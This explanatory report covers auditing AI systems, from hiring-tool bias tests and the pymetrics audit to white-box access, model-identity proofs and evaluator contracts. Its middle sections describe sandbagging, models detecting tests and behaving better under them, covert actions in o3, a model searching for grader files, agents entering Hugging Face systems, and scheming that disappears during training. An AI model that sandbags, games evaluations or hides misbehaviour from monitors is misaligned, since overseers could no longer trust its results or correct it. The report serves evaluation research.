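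The test also does not identify the source of the difference, which could be the training data, the developer's instructions or an interaction between them. To find out, the auditor would need to vary the instructions or see more of the system.

### What the result means in law

A paired-input result does not establish whether the tool is illegal. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral process produces substantially different outcomes for different groups. The worked example is most relevant to disparate treatment. A court would also have to consider how the employer used the tool's output and whether the names signaled ethnicity or something else.

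For disparate impact, US guidelines suggest a rough test called the four-fifths rule. It compares the selection rate of the least successful group with that of the most successful one:

impact ratio = lowest selection rate / highest selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. In the worked example it is 32.4/34.6, or about 0.94, so the tool would pass despite the evidence that names affected its decisions. If the tool had selected both versions in only 30 pairs instead of 300, with the same 46 and 24 disagreements, the rates would be 7.6% and 5.4% and the ratio would fall to 0.71, but McNemar's statistic would not change.

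A tool can also pass a paired-input test but have a disparate impact. If a hiring tool ignored names but favored uninterrupted employment, it might reject more women because more of them had taken time off to care for children. To detect this, the auditor needs applications that resemble those of real candidates in each group, because matched pairs remove the differences that produce the disparity.

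### Language models as résumé screeners

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* describes earlier research in which language models screening résumés reproduced many of the gender and race disparities found in older hiring software. This pattern varies by model and group. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five commonly used models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the candidates' apparent gender and race at random, which follows the same logic as making exact pairs.

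On average, the models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points, about the size of the difference in the worked example. An auditor who compared Black and white names without separating men from women could have missed part of this pattern, because opposite effects can cancel out.

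The models in that experiment, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Repeating a paired-input test on a newer model is much easier than repeating a laboratory trial, because the auditor can reuse the résumés and does not have to recruit participants.

### The pymetrics audit

Some hiring tools are harder to test in this way. The company pymetrics assessed job applicants through twelve online games based on psychological studies. For each employer, it trained a model to recognise applicants who played like the employer's best staff. Pymetrics said that every model it deployed met the four-fifths rule, and in 2020 it gave computer scientists from Northeastern University privileged access to check this claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "cooperative audit".

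The auditors had more than black-box access. They received internal documents, source code, seven completed work files from client projects and the full dataset for one of them. They needed the code to check pymetrics's process for building models, not just one finished model. A paired-input test would also have shown little, because applicants' race and gender were not inputs to the models. Unequal outcomes could arise only if groups tended to play the games differently.

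The auditors investigated five issues:

| Issue | Finding |
|---|---|
| Whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly | It did, for all five racial and ethnic categories and both gender categories |
| Whether the models used demographic data as an input | They did not, and the training data contained no obvious substitutes such as postcodes |
| Whether corrupted or deliberately biased training data could get an unfair model past the checks | The auditors tried to do this and failed |
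| Whether an employee could release an unfair model | The software did not prevent it, but staff had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions and a second data scientist reviewed their work |
| Whether the way pymetrics prepared its data could distort the fairness check | Some groups had more missing data than others, but filling the gaps by other methods made no substantive difference |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits they had set. They could not fully check whether the people in the company's fairness test resembled real applicants, though an internal study from pymetrics gave some reassurance. They also had to trust that the code they received was the code in use, but they watched an employee build and deploy a model and saw the same process.

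The university and pymetrics agreed the terms before the audit began. Pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret from pymetrics and worked on a virtual machine that the company provided to keep its code and data from leaking. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly. The company could review the auditors' documents, but the auditors had the final say over the text, and the confidentiality terms covered only the company's code, data and internal manuals. The auditors also published the contract and budget.

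*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountability done well. Other researchers have cited the same case as an example of audits that cover a narrow range of concerns, often chosen in advance by the developer. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to examine combinations of race and gender. Checking race and gender only separately can miss a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of four groups apply, and a tool selects 40% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 30% of Black women. The impact ratio is 0.89 for race alone and for gender alone, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule, but its selection rate for Black women is only 0.6 times that for white women.

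The auditors also did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule in a large enough sample, but it would be useless to employers and arbitrary for applicants.

Readers may also question the auditors' independence, because four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper. The paper states that they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. Readers can assess the arrangement from its published terms, but participation was voluntary, and a company that expected to fail could have declined. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early audits of hiring systems and concludes that auditing alone would not produce accountability. It recommends specific standards for what counts as an audit, enforced by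 regulators.

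## What testing from outputs alone can miss

If the pymetrics auditors had seen only the finished models, they could have compared selection rates but could not have learned what would stop an employee from releasing an unfair model. Casper and colleagues argue that because of gaps like this, black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

### Rare failures, hidden causes and dormant abilities

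Casper and colleagues cite research in which typical test sets missed backdoors and other failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. For example, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials of the hospital's chatbot still knows almost nothing about whether one odd phrase would trigger a failure.

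White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can send messages from users who call themselves conservative or liberal and compare the replies, but even if 100 pairs of replies are even-handed, the next pair might not be. With white-box access, the auditor can also try to train a classifier to detect the user's stated politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model may not be representing the information it would need to pander. Success would be weaker evidence that the model panders, because a model can represent a user's politics without letting them affect its answers.

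Outputs also leave the cause of a failure unclear. The training data, the system prompt or a filter could each produce the same wrong answer, and a black-box auditor cannot examine these parts separately. Asking the model for an explanation is a poor substitute, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers. The developer needs to know the cause to fix the failure permanently. Training the model on the failed examples may leave the underlying problem in place, and a developer who knows the auditor's questions could correct only those answers.

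Some abilities may not appear until someone modifies the model. Models can learn harmful material from internet data. Developers train them not to use it, but their ability to use it can survive that training. Other people may restore that ability if the weights leak, or if the developer publishes them or lets customers fine-tune the model. An auditor allowed to fine-tune the model can look for such abilities before release.

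Google lobbied the European Union on the draft AI Act in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But they concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and in 2024 they described thorough analysis of large models' internals as an open challenge. White-box access gives auditors more ways to find problems, but it does not let them prove that a large model is safe.

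### How far this conflicts with the minimum-access argument

Most of this is compatible with Cen and Alur's case for black-box access as a minimum, because the two papers focus on different kinds of claim. A limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates concerns an average over a known population of applicants. Auditors can measure averages well by sampling, and whether a tool meets the limit doesn't depend on the reasons behind its scores. A claim that nobody could use a model to build a weapon concerns the worst case over every input and every later modification, so sampling is a poor way to check it.

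Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning. In hiring, that reasoning would matter in itself under a law that considers how the employer reached its decisions as well as the outcomes. Under a law that regulates only outcomes, it would matter mainly as a warning that the outcomes could change with a different group of applicants.

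Both kinds of claim are harder to test when the outputs misrepresent the system. A model may underperform on purpose, behave better because it detects the test, sit behind a filter that the tester cannot see, or differ from the model the public uses.

### Sandbagging

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, lists sandbagging among the deceptive behaviours that researchers have observed in frontier models since late 2024. The models studied included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old.

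A score cannot reveal sandbagging by itself. If a model is able to answer a share *a* of the questions and deliberately fails a share *s* of those, the tester sees

observed score = *a* × (1 − *s*)

A score of 45% could come from a model that answers as well as it can, or from one that could answer 60% of the questions correctly but withholds a quarter of those answers. Asking more questions makes the 45% more precise but does not help the tester tell which kind of model produced it. Mistaking the second kind for the first is most serious when a developer relies on a low score to justify weaker safeguards.

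The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to draw out its model's abilities in ways that minimise the risk of such deception. An outside expert with only an ordinary interface has few ways to check whether the developer succeeded.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may also behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Some models reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names such as "grader.py". Hobbhahn is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

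In 2026 developers reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark had all speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. Anthropic also checked Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. It found such signs at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the reasoning. Later, using a different tool for translating internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time. The models and detection methods differed, so these figures do not show a trend.

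Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. When they removed passages about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions (misbehaviour that the model conceals) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing the reasoning might disrupt the model's behaviour in other ways, but that alone would not easily explain why the two changes had opposite effects. A tester who saw only o3's outputs would not have known that awareness of being evaluated was lowering the rate.

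How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *d* in ordinary use, recognises a share *r* of the tests at random, and always behaves well when it does. The tester then sees

observed rate = (1 − *r*) × *d*

If the true rate of misbehaviour, *d*, is 5% and the model recognises a fifth of the tests, the observed rate is 4%, a modest error. If it recognises 95% of them, the observed rate is 0.25%. At that level of recognition, 300 trials without misbehaviour would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 20% instead of 1%. The error could also be large if the model recognised few tests overall but those were mostly the ones that gave it a chance to misbehave.

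Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects every black-box evaluation. That is a sensible precaution for tests of deception but too broad as a general rule. Test awareness alone does not enable a model to answer hard virology questions correctly, so a high score remains good evidence of ability. Awareness mainly weakens reassuring results from models that can change their behaviour when tested.

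### Safeguards that act without notice

When Claude Opus 4 refused most of SecureBio's questions, the testers could at least see the refusals. A filter can also, without notice, replace an answer with a vague one or pass the request to a weaker model. A tester who sees only the outputs can then mistake a blocked request for a gap in the model's knowledge.

Suppose a new model would answer 60% of a test's questions correctly, a weaker model would answer 30%, and a filter sends 40% of the questions to the weaker model. If the filter picks questions without regard to difficulty, the tester records

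0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%

If the developer's previous model scored 50% without a filter, the new model would seem slightly worse, although its real score would be ten points higher. A real filter would probably divert the most hazardous questions, so the tester would learn least about the most worrying subjects.

The 48% may still accurately measure what customers can get from the product, but it understates what the model could do if the filter failed.

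The simplest remedy is for the developer to label each reply with the model that produced it and any filter that intervened. The tester can then report the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and blocked requests separately. Detailed labels could help an attacker learn what the filters catch, which is a reason to give the labels only to vetted testers.

### A different model behind the interface

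The model that an expert tests may also differ from the one the public uses, as happened when ARC Prize tested a preview of o3. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two possible causes other than deception by the developer: a routing service that secretly substitutes a different model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. A substitute model can also write competent replies, so the quality of a reply doesn't reliably show which model produced it.

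### Reading the reasoning and comparing versions

A tester who reads a model's chain of thought can still miss a great deal. In Mythos Preview, signs of awareness were about eight times as common in the model's internal activity as in its chain of thought. The chain of thought is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing.

Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to a model's internal activity as well, and to versions of the model in which the developer has suppressed internal signals associated with awareness of being tested. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common, which suggests that the ordinary tests had understated them. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators receive whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they do not need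 it or that an alternative works as well.

These tools also have limits. Anthropic derived its detectors from contrasting sets of prompts, so they may respond to a difference between the sets other than the intended one. Suppressing one signal may leave others that the model can use to recognise a test. An evaluator who receives a model from the developer with the signal already suppressed has to trust that the suppression worked.

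Comparing the ordinary model with a helpful-only version can show how much of a low score is due to refusals and filters, but it is less informative when both scores are low. The helpful-only version may have lost some ability, as SecureBio's results for GPT-5 suggest, or both versions may be sandbagging. A model that no longer refuses may still recognise a test and underperform in it. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks can provide further evidence, but if its score rises, the tester has to work out whether the model had been withholding an ability or learned a new one during fine-tuning.

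### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

A tester can check for a substituted model statistically, without seeing any weights. The method is a two-sample test, which compares the replies from two interfaces to see whether they could plausibly have come from the same source. It works as follows:

1. Choose prompts that produce varied replies, and use the same settings on both interfaces.
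2. Send each prompt many times to interface A and interface B, and save the replies.
3. Score the similarity of pairs of replies, for example by the share of characters that match. Calculate the average for pairs from A (*S*_AA), pairs from B (*S*_BB) and pairs with one reply from each (*S*_AB).
4. Combine the averages into a measure of difference, *D* = *S*_AA + *S*_BB − 2*S*_AB. If both interfaces serve the same model, *D* should be close to zero.
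5. Mix all the replies to each prompt together, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate *D* again. Repeat this thousands of times.
6. Count how often the random groups give a *D* at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a tree. One interface answers "oak" 70% of the time and "elm" 30%, and the other gives each answer half the time. If identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0, the average similarities are 0.58 within the first interface, 0.50 within the second and 0.50 between them, so *D* is 0.08. With 100 replies from each interface in these proportions, about 6 in 1,000 random regroupings would give a difference at least this large. With 20 replies from each, about a third would, so the tester could not tell whether the interfaces differ. Using many prompts makes the test more sensitive.

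An expert who tested a model before release could save the replies, repeat the prompts on the public product, and compare the two sets of replies statistically. A small p-value would show that the two interfaces behave differently, but not why. The developer may have changed the model, the system prompt or the filters, or may be running the same weights on different hardware. The difference may also have no effect on safety.

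A large p-value gives limited reassurance. A test with prompts about trees would not detect a service that substitutes another model only for questions about viruses. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also send them to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one.

### Proving which model answered

Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype released as open-source software in November 2026, provides cryptographic evidence instead. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. Each reply then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the tester check that those weights produced the reply without seeing the weights themselves.

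Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the time and storage requirements for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters and publicly available weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to create and covers roughly 16 million requests. A single high-end graphics chip then produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

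At these speeds, an outside evaluation could already use such proofs. SecureBio's virology test requires at least 3,220 answers. If each request were 1,024 tokens long, one chip would need a little over eight hours to generate the proofs, and the tester would need about 15 hours to check them. Long chains of reasoning would increase both times. The tester could save time by requesting proofs for only a random sample of replies, chosen after the replies arrive, provided the developer had kept the records needed to produce the proofs. If the developer had substituted another model for 10% of the replies, a sample of 60 would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one substituted reply.

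Proving which weights produced every public reply would be much harder, because it takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. Without some proofs from the public service, an evaluator could confirm which weights produced the test replies, but not that customers' replies come from the same weights.

The software also needs further checking. The team wrote formal proofs that the protocol is secure and a verifier that follows it, but does not promise that the technical paper, the formal protocol and the working code all match. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress".

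Even a perfect proof would only identify the weights that produced a reply. It would reveal whether a filter had secretly sent a request to another model, since the reply would not match the commitment to the weights. But it would not detect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, because a model has the same weights whether it underperforms in a test or does its best.

Specialised hardware is another way to check a model's identity. Some modern chips can attest that nobody has tampered with the code running on them and that the expected model is loaded. But as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out, this requires trusting the company that designed and made the hardware.

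### Problems that arise before the final version

Even if an expert can confirm that the final model is the one in public use, the most important events may have happened before its release. Apollo Research warned in September 2026 that while only a company's staff are using a misaligned model, the model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo added that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs and how staff respond to a warning.

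In Apollo's main example, AI agents from OpenAI got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, in July 2026. According to Dubach (2026), OpenAI said the agents involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. Apollo says testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The incident also supports Apollo's argument about procedures, because the agents' tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring all affected what they could do. An expert who tested only the model through an interface would not have seen those conditions.

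Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also argues that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers do not want, could appear partway through training and be gone by the end. A final model could hide its scheming only if it chose its moments well enough to avoid obvious misbehaviour and if researchers could not understand its reasoning. An earlier version might be worse at choosing its moments, or its reasoning might be easier to understand.

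Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the training process at three depths:

| Assessment | What the outside expert examines | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Behaviour and raw reasoning of versions saved during training | A worrying tendency that appears and then disappears from view |
| Data inspection | Training examples, tasks, reward signals and the model's attempts at the tasks | Whether training actually rewarded the tendency, and whether one faulty dataset or many tasks caused it |
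| Process review | A record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded | Whether repeated corrections removed the visible signs but left the problem |

A process review matters because individually reasonable corrections can add up to a problem. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by adding training examples with more acceptable reasoning, the model may eventually learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it then does.

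Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, though it considers this likely, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a true schemer emerge in the wild. Apollo also has an interest in the proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments. The case for starting with checkpoints is still fairly strong, because the developer can run an outsider's tests on its own machines while training continues, so the tests need not delay the release.

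Other researchers want testing to cover more than the final version. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that outside experts examine models' alignment and how developers monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally. Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI covers training, evaluation and internal use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including after release when the developer adds tools or when outside research finds ways to get better performance from it.

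### Tying confidence to access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how certain an auditor's conclusion can be. That certainty depends partly on access and partly on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. The AALs are separate from the levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier, which specify what a tester receives.

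AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the organisation. The proposal sets this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Depending on the audit, the evidence could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff.

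The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Better tools for proving which model produced an answer would partly help, but the auditor would also need to know whether the company had hidden another model, an internal use or an unfavourable test result.

The levels discourage auditors from drawing broad conclusions from narrow access. Suppose two experts find no sign of deception in the same model, one after a week of black-box queries and the other after inspecting the training data, internal activity and monitoring records. Both can report "no evidence found", but the second had many more chances to find it. But deeper access does not guarantee a better audit, because an expert who has the weights but no reliable method for interpreting them may learn less than one with a well-designed set of questions.

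Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. The hospital chatbot's result of 0 failures in 300 cases would lapse if the developer replaced the March version or changed its filters, and the hospital would have to commission a new test.

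## Contract terms on secrecy, publication and independence

Brundage and colleagues want experts to publish each finding with the assumptions behind it. Experts can do so only if their contract allows it, and the parties usually sign the contract before anyone knows what the tests will show. In November 2025, OpenAI published clauses from more than one of its agreements with outside testers. The clauses' definitions overlap but do not match exactly.

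### What a tester agrees to keep secret

One confidentiality clause covers any information about OpenAI that the tester receives or can see during the work, including the company's finances, customers, technology and research. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the tester's own work product, which in such contracts usually means notes, transcripts, scores and draft reports. The tester may use all of this only to perform services for OpenAI. A tester who finds a dangerous ability therefore needs OpenAI's permission to describe it, or even to say that the contract allowed only three days of testing.

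Another clause also protects the outputs of OpenAI's non-public models. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. Results from a model released by then can therefore lose this protection. But the definition includes individual versions and snapshots, so an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model that is never released appears to stay non-public indefinitely. Testing those versions often reveals the most about what a model could do without its safeguards.

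The exceptions to secrecy are fairly standard. Testers do not have to keep secret what is already public through no fault of their own, what they can show they already had, or what they rightfully received from someone else. One agreement also exempts discoveries by colleagues who had no access to OpenAI's confidential information, and non-commercial research results obtained from the version sold to the public. If a law or a court requires disclosure, the tester must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the published exceptions covers a voluntary warning to a regulator or the public.

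In one agreement, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses each piece of information, so it would end in March 2028 for a document shared in March 2026. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this field, since OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in much less.

Suppose the virologists with 300 unpublished questions signed an agreement that contained all these clauses. They would be in roughly the following position.

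| Material | Can the team publish it? |
|---|---|
| The 300 questions written beforehand | Yes, if the team can show that it had them before the contract |
| Questions written during the contract | Only with OpenAI's written approval, because they are work product |
| The helpful-only model's answers and score | Only with written approval, even after the ordinary model goes on sale |
| Answers from the product on general sale | They are exempt from confidentiality in non-commercial research, though another clause still requires approval of the text |
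| OpenAI's statement about its internal results | Not for two years without approval, and longer if it contains a trade secret |
| The number of days and queries allowed | Only with permission, if the contract specifies them |

The team would be wise to deposit a dated copy of its questions with somebody else before it connects to the model.

The publication clause lets testers use their work for research and teaching if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after such reviews. But the clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval, and it sets no deadline for a reply. OpenAI could therefore block publication because it disliked a finding, even if it never does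 so.

### Veto, redaction and delay

A publication veto lets a developer block a whole report. A redaction right lets it remove specified information, so readers may get a conclusion without the evidence for it. A right to delay lets it postpone the report, usually to fix a weakness before attackers read about it.

These differences affect what the public can infer from published reports. Suppose outside experts complete ten assessments and find serious problems in three, but a developer with a veto blocks two of the critical reports. The public sees eight reports, one of them critical, so serious problems seem to occur in 12.5% of assessments instead of 30%. If the developer could only redact reports, all ten conclusions would appear, but readers might be unable to check some of them.

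Delaying publication does the most harm around a release. If an expert finishes a report a week before the launch and the developer holds it for 90 days, customers use the product for nearly 12 weeks without knowing what the expert found. The delay may be justified for a working jailbreak, but it is harder to defend for a problem the developer has no plan to fix.

Testers can reduce the damage from all three if they have the right to tell readers that the developer removed something and whether it mattered. In the example above, an announcement that two reports existed but could not be published would warn readers not to rely on the 12.5%. METR did this for its GPT-5 report. In a reply to a reader, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report sent to OpenAI.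 He said none of them had affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust him on that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback, mostly to wording, and kept its conclusions. It agreed that the risk was low, but judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic's veto did not prevent a critical review, but a veto can make authors cautious from the start, and readers cannot see that effect.

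Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal risk report and expected different terms in future. Anthropic had announced such terms five days earlier, on 15 October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what its six embedded METR evaluators publish. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio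 and the consulting company Accenture, but evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's programme followed in November. Its four embedded evaluators, each with its own scope, can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce describes its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research on the other evaluators' terms.

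| Arrangement | Access | Developer's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction of any part, neither of them used |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | "Employee-like" access, with company equipment and a workspace | No veto, but redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and delay |
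| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training runs | Redaction and delay |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Redaction and delay, and no published results on internal-only models |

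Apollo's terms are better for readers than the approval clause OpenAI published a year earlier, because they rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can still redact evidence that supports a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how this affects the conclusion and readers' ability to assess it. Apollo plans two reports, each listing the questions Apollo could not assess.

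The most serious limit in Transluce's terms is that its public report will cover only released models, although its staff can examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use. Apollo Research has argued that some of the worst failures would occur while a model is still internal. The report would leave out any such failure that Transluce found.

The finding would still reach people with power over the company, because Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety independently of the company's executives. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. These terms make it harder for a manager to bury a result, but they protect less against an interest that the whole organisation shares, because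 the committee is part of the foundation's board and not an outside regulator.

Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has also agreed to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure places little burden on OpenAI. Transluce will record its working conditions in AEF-1, a standard format from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators use the format too, readers will be able to compare the conditions behind different reports.

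METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and its staff will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. It may be very useful, but it is not the same kind of scrutiny as METR's.

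### What Anthropic removed in November 2026

METR's next major report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much a company with a right to redact can remove, even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusions. The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two to three full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

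METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can examine some of the evidence. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A sceptical reader could conclude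 from these figures that the true number is lower than the one METR settled on.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's agreement allowed it to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

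Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up its competitors' work. This reason is plausible, since competitors would like to know which uses of AI speed up research, and a company worried about the pace of AI development has a safety reason not to tell them. But the reason is hard to limit to a few details, because an assessment of how quickly a company is improving its models consists largely of information that competitors could use.

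Readers lose more from the redactions because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to interpret it. Another competent team might have reached a different estimate from the same documents, but no outside team can now check.

Readers cannot tell from the published numbers how much the redacted evidence mattered. The benchmark index gave 1.9 and METR's overall estimate was about 2, so the redacted evidence may have moved the central estimate very little. All of that evidence may have agreed with the index, or some may have pointed to, say, 1.2 and some to 3, and METR may have judged that the two sides cancelled out. Readers would want a much wider margin of error in the second case.

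An evaluator could publish two estimates, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on everything it saw. Readers would then know how much the confidential evidence changed the estimate, and in which direction, without seeing that evidence. A developer might object that the difference reveals something confidential, though a single number would reveal far less than the data behind it.

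Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. In November it let METR state its conclusions freely but removed most of the best evidence from the report. What the reviewers had seen probably explains this difference better than the contract terms do. The October reviewers had seen only the risk report, while the November team had spent eleven weeks with the company's research data. Readers therefore can't tell from a developer's rights alone how much of the evidence will be published.

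### How access exposed a difference between two reports

METR's access to confidential documents did benefit the public in another way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic said about AI speeding up its research in the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, the company said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

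METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public version described this as "less than two", which is accurate but gives the impression of a comfortable margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two.

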